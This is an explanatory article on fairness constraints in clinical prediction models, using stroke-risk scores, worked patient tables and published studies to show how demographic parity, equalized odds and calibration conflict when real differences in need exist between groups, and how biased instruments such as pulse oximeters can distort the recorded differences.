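# Fairness constraints and real clinical differences in medical AI

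## What is a fairness constraint, and when does it meet a real clinical difference?

A fairness constraint is a condition that a model's outputs or errors must meet across groups of people, whatever else the model's builders want to achieve. In medicine, the groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which discrimination law restricts unequal treatment. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) cites an estimate that 65 per cent of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Many illnesses are more common in some protected groups than in others, so requiring equal results can conflict with treating patients according to how ill they are.

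Stroke prevention is one example. In atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, blood can pool in the upper chambers of the heart, clot and travel to the brain. Anticoagulants (blood thinners) prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding, so doctors estimate a patient's stroke risk before prescribing them. Lowres, Olivier and colleagues (2019), in *Estimated stroke risk, yield, and number needed to screen for atrial fibrillation*, pooled 19 studies that had screened 141,220 people and found 1,539 new cases, and applied the European treatment rule of the time. Every new patient aged 75 or over qualified for a firm recommendation of an anticoagulant, as did 66 per cent of those aged 65 to 74 and about 27 per cent of those under 60. An AI system that applied this rule to a hospital's records would flag every 75-year-old with the condition, but would not flag most 45-year-olds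 with it. A young patient who later has a stroke might call that bias, as might an old one who bleeds, but the difference might also correctly reflect who has strokes.

### From a patient's record to a treatment

Doctors usually make the estimate with a points score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc. *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases* lists one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74, and two each for an earlier stroke and an age of 75 or more. The target variable, meaning the quantity the model predicts, is a stroke or another blockage by a clot. Each total corresponds to an expected yearly risk, which doctors compare with a threshold to decide whether to prescribe anticoagulants. The American Heart Association's *AHA Clinical Update 2023 Guideline Diagnosis Management AFib Slide Set* recommends them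 from a risk of 2 per cent a year and calls them reasonable between about 1 and 2 per cent. Setting the threshold involves a value judgement. Of 50 patients at exactly 2 per cent, one would have a stroke that year without the drug, and treating all 50 would expose the other 49 to a risk of bleeding without benefit.

A man of 75 with no other illness gets two points for age alone, which is enough to reach the threshold. The unanimous result above 75 therefore follows from how the score is calculated, and it cannot show that age should add points. Showing that requires records of who went on to have strokes. *Young Male Patients with Atrial Fibrillation and CHA2DS2-VASc Score of 1*, which followed 190,210 patients, found that those under 50 had the lowest yearly risk even among people with the same score. *Impact of age on thromboembolic events in patients with non‐valvular atrial fibrillation*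 also found that risk rises with age, and that it is already raised between 50 and 65, where the score gives no points for age. So the difference in risk between old and young patients is real, but the score reflects it only roughly.

Much more complex models follow the same chain of inputs, target variable, predicted risk, threshold and treatment. In *Development and validation of the GLORIA-AF Stroke Weighted Risk Score*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted stroke within three years for 20,517 patients using several models. They measured accuracy by the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. Their new points score reached 0.661, a standard regression 0.669, and two machine-learning methods, a random forest and XGBoost, 0.659 and 0.667. None of these differed significantly from the points score. Neural networks also follow this chain. *Machine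 Learning and Arrhythmia* describes one, built from Korean insurance records, that scored 0.727 on a similar scale, against 0.651 for CHA₂DS₂-VASc. Fairness constraints apply to all these models in the same way because they are defined only in terms of predictions, decisions and outcomes.

### Four constraints on one table of patients

Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, count more than two dozen definitions of fairness in the literature. One invented table can show the four that matter most here. Suppose a model predicts patients' ten-year risk of stroke without treatment, using high blood pressure as its only input, and flags those whose risk is 20 per cent or more.

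| Age | Blood pressure | Patients | Predicted risk | Flagged | Have a stroke | No stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | High | 80 | 40% | Yes | 32 | 48 |
| 75 | Normal | 20 | 10% | No | 2 | 18 |
| 45 | High | 20 | 40% | Yes | 8 | 12 |
| 45 | Normal | 80 | 10% | No | 8 | 72 |

The base rate (the share of a group that has the outcome) is 34 per cent among the older patients and 16 per cent among the younger. Let A be the protected attribute, Y the outcome (1 for a stroke), S the predicted risk and D the decision (1 for a flag).

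**Demographic parity** requires the model to select each group at the same rate: P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b). Here the model flags 80 per cent of the old and 20 per cent of the young, so it fails badly. Gao and colleagues note that medical researchers seldom use this constraint because so many conditions differ in frequency between groups; multiple sclerosis, for instance, is more common in women. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) states that a gap appears whenever true prevalence differs, even if the model is perfectly calibrated and unbiased. Selection rates can still help in checking a model. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* compared them to see whether its models recovered known differences in prevalence, so a gap of the right size counted in a model's favour.

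**Conditional demographic parity** requires equal rates only among patients who share the same values of some set of legitimate factors Z: P(D = 1 | Z = z, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Z = z, A = b). *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* describes these as factors that might explain justified differences. If Z is blood pressure, the model passes, since it flags everyone with high pressure and nobody else. If Z is empty, the constraint is the same as demographic parity. Nearly all the argument is therefore about which factors Z may include. Something close to this constraint is already in use. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) lists a new quality measure under which health systems compare how many patients receive the anticoagulants that the guideline calls for, by sex, race and ethnicity, or social circumstances.

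**Equalized odds** requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in each group, that is, P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for both y = 1 and y = 0. Among people who will have a stroke, the model flags 32 of 34 older patients (94 per cent) and 8 of 16 younger ones (50 per cent). Among people who will not, it flags 48 of 66 older patients (73 per cent) and 12 of 84 younger ones (14 per cent). As a result, more strokes are missed in younger patients, and more older patients get drugs they don't need. Checking for equalized odds can reveal serious harm. Gao and colleagues cite chest X-ray models that missed disease more often in under-served groups such as Hispanic women, which could delay their treatment.

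**Calibration** within groups means that, in each group, x per cent of the patients given a risk of x per cent have the outcome: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every s and a. The table meets this condition. Of the patients given 40 per cent, 32 of 80 in one group and 8 of 20 in the other have strokes; of those given 10 per cent, 2 of 20 and 8 of 80 do. Calibration has to be checked separately in each group. Xie and colleagues report 0.992 observed strokes for each stroke their score predicted, which is very close to 1, but a score that overstated risk in one group and understated it in another could produce the same figure.

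So a single model with no arithmetic mistakes satisfies two of the constraints and violates the other two. When base rates differ, no model can in general satisfy all four.

### Inputs, selection rates and errors

The model in the table does not use a patient's age as an input, but it selects old and young patients at different rates and makes different errors about them. None of these three facts implies the others.

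The opposite case occurs in CHA₂DS₂-VASc itself, where a protected attribute is an input but changes nobody's treatment. Women receive a point for their sex, but the treatment threshold is three points for women and two for men, so an otherwise identical man and woman always get the same recommendation. Xie and colleagues report that European guidance has since moved to a version without the sex point. Equal selection rates can also occur with unequal error rates. A clinic that treated 50 patients from each half of the table, choosing the older patients by blood pressure and the younger ones by lottery, would achieve demographic parity. But it would treat 59 per cent of the older patients who were going to have strokes and only about 50 per cent of the younger ones.

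Removing the attribute from the inputs is harmless only if it adds no information to the other inputs. If high blood pressure in the table instead meant a risk of 50 per cent at 75 and 20 per cent at 45, a model without age would have to give all 100 of these patients the same figure, 44 per cent. That is too low for the older patients and more than double the actual risk for the younger ones. The model would no longer be calibrated within each age group, and using age would restore that calibration. The stroke data look more like this second table, because patients under 50 have fewer strokes than older patients with the same score. Leaving an attribute out of the inputs also may not stop a model from using it, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, machine-learning models can infer race from medical images.

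Unequal error rates are harder to interpret. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) considered the best predictor that the inputs allow, one that returns each patient's true probability of the outcome given those inputs. They worked through six patterns in which groups can differ. Equal error rates followed automatically in only one, where a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it, and then only if the model did not use group membership. The table shows why error rates can differ even with this predictor. Half of the younger patients' strokes come from the large pool with normal blood pressure, where each person's risk is small, and no threshold on true risk can catch those strokes without flagging everybody. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal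 performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately record real disparities between groups. Neher and Wolfson likewise treat a performance gap as a first step, and say that whether it is unfair depends on how large it is, whom it affects and what the model is for. A gap can also come from sparse data or a badly specified model, so it is still worth investigating.

### Need and capacity to benefit

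Pfohl and colleagues rely heavily on the assumption that the benefit of treatment rises with risk and that there is enough treatment for everyone above the threshold. If this assumption fails, even an accurate risk score can lead clinicians to treat the wrong patients.

Clinical need is how badly a patient will fare without treatment, and capacity to benefit is how much better the patient will fare with it. In an invented example, two patients could be given an anticoagulant, and the bad outcome is a stroke or a major bleed. The first has a 40 per cent chance of that outcome without the drug and 36 per cent with it, because a stomach ulcer makes bleeding likely and cancels most of the gain. The second has a 20 per cent chance without the drug and 8 per cent with it. The first patient has twice the need, but the second stands to gain three times as much (12 percentage points against 4). If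 Y⁰ is the outcome without treatment and Y¹ the outcome with it, where 1 means the bad outcome, then need is P(Y⁰ = 1) and capacity to benefit is P(Y⁰ = 1) − P(Y¹ = 1), each for a patient with given characteristics. Both patients can have the drug if it is plentiful, but when there is only one hospital bed or one kidney, somebody has to choose whether to allocate it by need or by capacity to benefit.

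The choice can change many decisions. *New Artificial Intelligence Model Accurately Identifies Which Atrial Fibrillation Patients Need Blood Thinners*, from the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, describes a neural network that weighs each patient's stroke risk against the risk of major bleeding. It recommended no anticoagulant for around half of the patients whom current guidelines would treat. This result came from existing records, and Vivek Reddy, one of the project's senior authors, left the effect on patients to be tested in future randomised trials. The American Heart Association's guideline advises doctors not to withhold anticoagulants from high-risk patients because of a bleeding score alone.

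Need is also hard to measure because doctors treat the patients they worry about. About 85 per cent of the patients in the data behind Xie and colleagues' score were already taking anticoagulants, so most of the recorded strokes happened despite the drug, and the predicted risk is largely risk under treatment. When Xie and colleagues checked the untreated patients separately, the score still ranked them better than the older score did, but a correct ranking does not guarantee that the percentages are right. Neher and Wolfson describe how this can distort a fairness audit. If one group receives effective treatment more often, it will have fewer strokes than a sound model predicted, and the model will appear to overstate that group's risk. They propose estimating Y⁰ for everyone, using one model of how untreated patients fare and another of who gets treated. The estimate is valid if either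 model is right.

### Why age, disability and race differ

Age is continuous, but models tend to divide it into categories. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) attributes this partly to algorithmic convenience. The stroke score also uses age categories, so treatment for an otherwise healthy man with atrial fibrillation goes from "reasonable" to "recommended" on his 75th birthday, though his heart is much as it was the day before. But the link between age and stroke is well documented, so people who disagree about the use of age tend to accept the clinical difference and argue about what should follow from it.

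Disability covers conditions as different as deafness, paralysis and advanced lung disease. These don't form a scale or a single group, so a base rate for "disabled patients" as a whole would describe hardly any of them. Some disabilities don't change a patient's need but do change how well a treatment is likely to work, so the dispute is about capacity to benefit. When a disability affects neither, the only remaining basis for treating the patient differently is someone's opinion of their quality of life.

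With race, the first question is whether a recorded difference is a difference in need at all. Racial categories track ancestry loosely, and they also track income, housing and access to doctors. In the cohort of Xie and colleagues, Asian patients made up 19 per cent of the participants and 28 per cent of those who had strokes. But when the researchers tested ethnicity and age alongside the other inputs, they retained only age as a predictor. The raw counts don't show whether the gap came from biology, other illnesses or the care these patients received. The same uncertainty led to the long dispute over a race term in the equation for kidney function.

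## What is lost when groups with different needs are given equal rates of care?

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients aged 75, of whom 300 need a certain treatment, and 1,000 patients aged 45, of whom 50 need it. It has 350 courses of the treatment, enough for everyone in need, and its doctors know exactly who those people are. To use all 350 courses under demographic parity, the doctors must treat 175 people in each age group, or 17.5 per cent. That leaves 125 of the older patients in need untreated. All 50 younger patients in need are treated, but the other 125 courses for their age group go to people who don't need them. The constraint causes all 250 mistakes, since the clinic had enough courses and the doctors knew who needed them.

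A different shared rate would not reduce the total number of mistakes. At 5 per cent, no younger patient gets unnecessary treatment, but 250 older patients who need treatment go without. At 30 per cent, every older patient who needs treatment gets it, but so do 250 younger patients who do not need it. Every rate in between also produces 250 mistakes, split between unnecessary treatment of younger patients and missed treatment of older ones.

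### The smallest possible error

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this holds for any predictor. Let p₇₅ and p₄₅ be the base rates of need in the two groups, q the rate at which the doctors treat both, and Err the share of a group about whom they decide wrongly. If a group has more people in need than treatments, at least the difference must go without. If it has more treatments than people in need, at least the difference must be wasted. So in each group

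Err ≥ |p − q|.

Adding the two groups together gives

Err₇₅ + Err₄₅ ≥ |p₇₅ − q| + |q − p₄₅| ≥ |p₇₅ − p₄₅|.

The last step holds because the distance from p₇₅ to p₄₅ through q is at least as long as the direct distance. In the clinic, the two error rates are 12.5 per cent each, which add up to the 25-point difference in base rates, so the doctors did as well as the bound allows. The bound also means that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates.

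The proof applies no matter how the predictions are made, so a better algorithm cannot avoid its conclusion. But the proof assumes that a missed patient and a needless treatment are equally bad, and that the records of need are correct.

The bound also ignores the size of the groups, which can hide the harm. If the clinic had 10,000 patients aged 45 instead of 1,000, it would make the fewest mistakes under parity by treating 5 per cent of each group. That would leave 250 older patients, a quarter of their age group, without treatment they need. The clinic would still have decided correctly for 97.7 per cent of its patients, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss the problem.

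By the same reasoning, relaxing the constraint to let the rates differ by some amount lowers the minimum error by only that amount. US employment regulators use a looser standard, the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes the rule as a general convention in fairness research. Under this rule, the clinic could treat 30 per cent of the older patients and 24 per cent of the younger ones, which still means 190 needless treatments.

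Equalized odds has no such effect on a perfect predictor. If the doctors treat everyone in need and nobody else, the true-positive rate is 100 per cent and the false-positive rate is zero in both groups. Under demographic parity, they cannot do this. If they treat 17.5 per cent of each group, they treat 58 per cent of the older patients in need and all of the younger ones, so equal treatment rates create unequal error rates.

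Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that the two constraints can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is random. A group's treatment rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is the group's base rate and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their treatment rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × (p₇₅ − p₄₅). When the base rates are unequal, this difference is zero only if TPR equals FPR, which means that people in need are no more likely to be treated than people not in need. A lottery for the 350 courses would satisfy both constraints, but on average it would reach only 61 of the 350 people in need.

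Bargh and his co-authors, who work at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, also give the main practical argument for demographic parity. Checking it requires no reliable record of who was in need, which is one reason many legal and professional frameworks adopt it. Bargh's team recommends that auditors compare base rates before relying on demographic parity.

### When predictions are imperfect

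Real models can't perfectly identify who is in need, and this creates another conflict, between calibration and equal errors. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) studied models that give each person a probability of having a condition. They considered three requirements: the probabilities are calibrated within each group, people with the condition receive the same average score in both groups, and people without it also receive the same average score in both groups. The last two restate equalized odds for scores. They proved that a model can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

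Take a group with base rate p, and let y be the average score of the people in need and x the average score of everyone else. Because calibrated scores match the share in need at every level, the average score across the whole group equals p. Therefore

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

At the clinic, p / (1 − p) is 0.43 for the older patients and 0.053 for the younger ones. Suppose the people in need have an average score of 60 per cent at both ages. Those not in need must then average 17 per cent among the older patients and 2 per cent among the younger ones. Healthy 75-year-olds therefore score about eight times as high as healthy 45-year-olds, though the model is calibrated and contains no mistake. The averages for healthy patients can also match only if the model predicts perfectly, giving everyone in need a score of 100 per cent (y = 1) and everyone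 else a score of 0 (x = 0).

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. In their medical example, a test estimates the probability that someone carries a disease more common in women. Either the probabilities are wrong for at least one sex, or healthy people of one sex get higher scores on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher scores on average than carriers of the other. The same would be true if a doctor estimated the probabilities.

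Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. It concerns the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. With FNR as the share of true cases that a model misses, she showed that

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that in each age group a model finds 80 per cent of the patients in need, and 60 per cent of the patients it flags are in need. If need is more common among older patients, the false-positive rates will differ, and here they are 23 per cent for older patients and 3 per cent for younger ones. When positive predictive value (PPV) is equal across groups but base rates are not, the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate or both must differ.

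Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The score's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Because recorded reoffending was 51 per cent among Black defendants and 39 per cent among white ones, both statements could be true, and no redesign of the score could have satisfied both parties. The false positives caused the outcry because a high score can mean a harsher penalty in court. Patients may have more reason to fear a false negative, since a high score in medicine usually leads to treatment.

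### One threshold or one for each group

A clinic that must treat every group at the same rate still has to decide whom to treat within each group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) worked out the best rule for bail decisions in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. In medical terms, let p(X) be the risk of a patient with record X, and let c be the harm and cost of treatment, measured in the same units as its benefit. Treating that patient adds p(X) − c to the total good. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is to treat everyone whose risk is above c, regardless of group. Under demographic parity, which requires equal treatment rates, the best rule is to treat the riskiest patients in each group until the required share is reached. The group with a larger share of high-risk patients therefore has a higher cut-off.

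An invented table shows how far apart the cut-offs can be. The clinic's base rates are the same, but the doctors now have only calibrated risks to guide their decisions.

| Risk | Aged 75 | Of these, in need | Aged 45 | Of these, in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 20 | 12 |
| 30% | 350 | 105 | 40 | 12 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| 2% | 250 | 5 | 850 | 17 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 50 |

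With a single threshold of 30 per cent, the clinic treats 650 older and 60 younger patients and reaches 309 of the 350 people in need. Demographic parity splits the same 710 courses equally, with 355 for each group. The older group's courses cover everyone at 60 per cent risk and 55 people at 30 per cent, leaving 295 others at 30 per cent untreated. The younger group's courses cover the top three rows and 205 people at 2 per cent risk. The clinic now reaches about 234 people in need instead of 309. Its effective cut-off is 30 per cent for patients aged 75 and 2 per cent for those aged 45, which implies that the same benefit counts for more in a younger patient.

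Corbett-Davies and his co-authors showed that requiring equal false-positive rates also leads to group-specific thresholds, though at different levels. In the table, for example, the single threshold identifies 95 per cent of the older patients in need but only 48 per cent of the younger ones, and its false-positive rates are 52 per cent for the older group and 4 per cent for the younger. As in the stroke example, these differences come from the distribution of risk: a third of the younger patients in need are spread among 850 people at 2 per cent risk.

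The clinic could bring these figures closer together by treating older patients only if their risk is at least 60 per cent and younger patients if theirs is at least 10 per cent. It would then find 60 per cent of the older patients in need and 66 per cent of the younger ones, with false-positive rates of 17 and 12 per cent. But a 75-year-old with a 30 per cent risk would go untreated, while a 45-year-old with a 10 per cent risk would get the drug.

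US guidelines on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, base treatment decisions on fixed thresholds for a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, with 7.5 per cent marking intermediate risk and 20 per cent marking high risk. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, estimated that a moderate dose lowers this risk by 27.5 per cent of its starting value. That is about 2 percentage points for a patient at 7.5 per cent and 5.5 points for one at 20 per cent. If the drug works equally well in every group and its harms are the same, it becomes worthwhile at the same level of risk in each. Using the same threshold for every group will then produce higher true-positive and false-positive rates in groups with more heart disease. In the paper's data, both rates were highest for Black patients and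 lowest for Asian patients, matching how often each group had the disease.

A developer who changes the scores to even out these errors changes what the thresholds mean. If a predicted risk of 7.5 per cent corresponds to a real risk of 5 per cent in one group and 10 per cent in another, a doctor who follows the guideline unknowingly applies a different standard to each group.

The same logic applies to screening. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses the example of type 2 diabetes, for which patients typically benefit from screening once their risk exceeds 1.5 per cent. Below that level, the drawbacks, such as time off work, tend to outweigh the chance of finding the disease early. Raising a low-risk group's screening rate to match another group's would therefore mostly add people whom screening leaves worse off.

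The case for a single threshold depends on those assumptions about benefit and harm. If a drug worked half as well or had much worse side effects in one group, the best threshold for that group would be different for clinical reasons.

### Experiments on clinical data

The theorems give the minimum loss that a constraint must cause. Several teams have measured the loss in practice, usually by adding a penalty when they train a model. Training normally minimises the model's prediction error. With the penalty, it minimises that error plus λ times the difference between groups, where λ sets the weight given to the difference.

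Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) ran the broadest of these tests in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They used records of 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, about 8.1 million from a US insurance database and 26,170 from intensive care in Boston. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They tried six kinds of fairness penalty, each at ten strengths, across 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute. The penalties usually reduced the differences they targeted, but they made the predictions worse within almost every group.

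Some loss is to be expected where needs differ. At Stanford, 0.7 per cent of patients under 30 died in hospital, against 4 per cent of those aged 75 to 89. But the penalties also made predictions worse for readmission, where rates varied only between 4.0 and 5.6 per cent across the age groups. The strongest penalty on unequal true-positive rates reduced the measured gap in predictions between age groups from 0.041 to 0.001, but the model became much worse at ranking patients of every age. Zhao and Gordon's bound gives a very low minimum error when base rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points, so it cannot alone explain that loss. Penalising differences in whole distributions of scores is stricter than requiring equal selection rates, and the training method may also have been crude.

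The unpenalised readmission model ranked 78 per cent of pairs correctly among Asian patients but only 66 per cent among Black patients. The penalties addressed the differences in scores without giving the model any better information about Black patients.

In their cardiovascular study, Pfohl, Xu and their co-authors tested whether fairness constraints would lead to better treatment decisions. They used insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 with no history of heart disease or statin use to predict who would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. They compared a model trained in the ordinary way on everybody with separate models for each group, models penalised for differences between groups, and models trained to focus on whichever group they served worst. They judged each model by its net benefit, the gain from treating the right patients minus the harm from treating the wrong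 ones. The risk threshold in a treatment guideline determines how gain and harm are weighted. At a threshold of 7.5 per cent, the benefit of treating one person who would have had a heart attack or stroke equals the harm of about 12 needless treatments, because 0.925 divided by 0.075 is roughly 12.

Once the researchers had corrected the thresholds for miscalibration, no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training. They also trained models with a penalty for violating equalized odds. A weak penalty did no harm and slightly improved calibration, since the original model overestimated risk. A strong penalty equalised the error rates by pushing everyone's score towards the average. The model then overestimated risk for people at low risk and underestimated it for people at high risk, and net benefit fell in all five racial and ethnic groups. Adjusting the thresholds recovered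 most of the loss, but the error rates then differed between groups again.

These findings are strong evidence against equalized odds for statins, but they depend on two assumptions that Pfohl and colleagues state. The records must be equally accurate for every group, and there must be no limit on how many people can have the drug. Statins are cheap and plentiful, but the conclusion applies less readily to a treatment in short supply.

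Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) found a similar result with medical images in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. They trained models on two public collections of chest X-rays to recognise a fracture, a collapsed lung or the absence of any disease, then compared performance by race, sex and age. The gaps by age were especially large, and the models performed worst on older patients. When the researchers raised the penalty far enough to achieve equalized odds, the models became worse for every group. Methods designed to help the worst-served group did no better than training the model on equal numbers of images from each group.

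Narla tested a different technique, which sets a separate threshold for each group without changing the trained model. The tests covered eight cases, including lending, education and criminal justice, using seven independent datasets. The method reduced the gap in selection rates for 9 of the 14 models with initial gaps above 20 points, but widened it for 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points. Most of the failures among models with initial gaps above 20 points came from groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, where a few cases can swing the result.

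Only one case concerned health. Its models used a US survey of 15,830 people to predict who would use a lot of medical care. With the constraint, the gap between racial groups fell from 7–9 points to about 1 point for two types of model. For the third, it rose from 9 points to 25, but this failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on records the model had not trained on. Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 percentage points under the constraint, partly because the software also switched to a goal that gives equal importance to finding users and non-users of care. The study did not test age or disability, where differences in need are often larger.

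### Making a model ignore age or sex

Another approach is to remove every trace of a protected attribute from the information a model uses. In the usual method, which Zhao and Gordon describe, one neural network converts each patient's record into a new set of numbers, and a second is trained to predict the patient's group from those numbers. Training continues until the second network can't predict the group. Any decision rule based on these numbers will select both groups at the same rate, so the bound on errors applies whichever rule is chosen.

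Signs of a patient's age or sex are often also evidence of disease. On a chest X-ray, thin bones and calcium in the wall of the aorta help to reveal age, and they are also signs of osteoporosis and arterial disease. A network that must hide age has to suppress them. Sex can also change what a test result means. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia below 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood in men and below 120 in women. A model that had to ignore sex would need a single cut-off. At 130 it would label many healthy women anaemic, and at 120 it would miss some anaemic men.

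A sign that looks the same at every age can indicate different chances of disease. Suppose a shadow on a scan is ten times as common in people with a disease as in people without it. If 30 per cent of 75-year-olds and 5 per cent of 45-year-olds have the disease, a 75-year-old with the shadow has an 81 per cent chance of having it, and a 45-year-old with the shadow has a 34 per cent chance. A model that ignored age would give both patients the same estimate (68 per cent, if the groups were the same size), and the younger patient might then have an operation that a correct estimate would have ruled out.

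A milder version of the method hides the group only among patients with the same diagnosis, so that differences between groups in how common the disease is can remain. Zhang and colleagues found that it also made the models worse for every group when they applied it strongly. Hiding an attribute could still help in some cases. If a hospital X-rayed its older patients on a different machine, a model might learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease, and that clue would fail anywhere else.

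### Levelling down

The X-ray result is an example of levelling down, making groups more equal by making one worse off and none better off. A constraint such as equalized odds measures only the difference between groups, so a clinic can satisfy it by improving care for one group or worsening care for the other. In the risk table, the single threshold selected 95 per cent of the older patients in need and 48 per cent of the younger ones. The clinic could make those figures equal by withholding treatment at random from about half of the older patients selected. Roughly 140 more older people in need would then go untreated, and no younger person would benefit.

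Demographic parity at the first clinic had a similar effect, though it is less obvious because the younger group received 125 extra treatments. None of those 125 people needed the treatment, so the older patients' loss improved nobody's health.

Levelling down can also be hard to see in the fairness figures. In one of Narla's lending cases, a model had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. After the constraint, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity, but the model now flagged about 40 per cent of borrowers in every income group, although only 20 per cent of borrowers actually defaulted. It had previously flagged under 4 per cent overall. The change of goal in the software also contributed to this increase. Anyone checking a medical model for fairness therefore needs to see each group's rates before and after the change, as well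 as the gap between groups.

One alternative, known as minimax fairness, is to minimise the error of whichever group has the highest error. Raising the better-served group's error does not help achieve this. In the X-ray tests, however, the methods built for minimax fairness did not beat simple balancing of the training data.

The main reply to the levelling-down objection is that the trade-off exists only for a fixed amount of information and money, and a hospital can often increase both. With more treatment available, the clinic in the risk table could lower its threshold from 30 to 10 per cent for everyone. It would treat 190 more people, 19 of them in need, and would find 66 per cent of younger patients in need instead of 48 per cent, without taking treatment away from any older patient. This works if the threshold was 30 per cent because treatment was scarce, but if it was chosen because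 of the drug's side effects, lowering it would do more harm than good.

Better information can reduce the conflict between calibration and equal errors. In the calculation based on Kleinberg and colleagues, people in need had an average score of 60 per cent, while healthy older patients averaged 17 per cent and healthy younger patients 2 per cent. If a new blood test raised the average for people in need to 90 per cent, the averages for healthy older and younger patients would fall to 4 and 0.5 per cent. The gap between these two groups would shrink from 15 points to less than 4 without a fairness constraint.

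Collecting more records of the same kind may not be enough to fix a model's poor performance for some groups. In the hospital study by Pfohl and colleagues, the readmission model performed worst for Black patients, who made up only 4 per cent of the Stanford records, which suggests a shortage of data. But the model also ranked white patients less accurately than Asian or Hispanic patients, even though white patients were by far the largest group, so the number of records cannot be the whole explanation. A hospital might need to measure something new about the patients for whom its model performs poorly.

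Better prediction cannot lower the minimum error under demographic parity, since the doctors in the first clinic already knew who needed treatment and still made 250 mistakes. The minimum falls only if the difference in need between the groups shrinks. If prevention reduced the share of 75-year-olds who need treatment from 30 to 20 per cent, the two groups' error rates would have to add up to at least 15 percentage points instead of 25.

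## How can a real difference in need be told from a flaw in the data?

The doctors in the invented clinic knew exactly how common need was in each age group. Real hospitals have only their records, and a difference in the records may come from illness, from the instruments that measured it or from who managed to see a doctor. If the difference is real, forcing equal rates sends treatment to the wrong people. If it is false, a model that follows the records does the same. A developer can check a recorded difference by asking four questions in turn:

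1. Do the instruments and records capture the outcome equally well in each group?
2. Is the recorded outcome the thing that matters, or a stand-in for it?
3. Did doctors test and treat similar patients in each group in the same way?
4. Does the difference remain when someone measures the outcome by another method, whose errors have a different cause?

The main danger is label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. A model trained on those records can learn to reproduce the error perfectly and still pass every test that uses the same records.

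### Instruments that work better on some patients

A pulse oximeter clips to a finger and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Measuring it directly requires blood from an artery, so hospitals mostly rely on the clip. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) cites laboratory studies in which the accuracy of some oximeters differed between people with light and dark skin, especially at low oxygen levels. If a device read three percentage points too high on dark skin, a patient at 87 per cent would appear to be at 90 and might miss treatment. A model trained on those readings would underestimate how often dark-skinned patients run short of oxygen, and more readings from the same device could not expose the mistake.

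Checking the data with a different instrument might show whether a difference in need is real. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, of people whose breathing is disturbed during sleep. Airflow sensors can detect these disturbances, called events, but sleep studies often use an oximeter to judge how severe the condition is. Scoring by oxygen picked up roughly 20 per cent fewer of the airflow events in Black participants than in white ones. Doctors commonly call sleep apnoea moderate from 15 events an hour, so a patient who should have scored 17 could score 14 and be diagnosed with mild disease. Airflow is a good check because measuring it doesn't depend on skin colour. But it doesn't measure oxygen, and if the same pause in breathing lowers some people's oxygen less, part of the gap could be real.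 Arterial blood samples could show how much of the gap is real.

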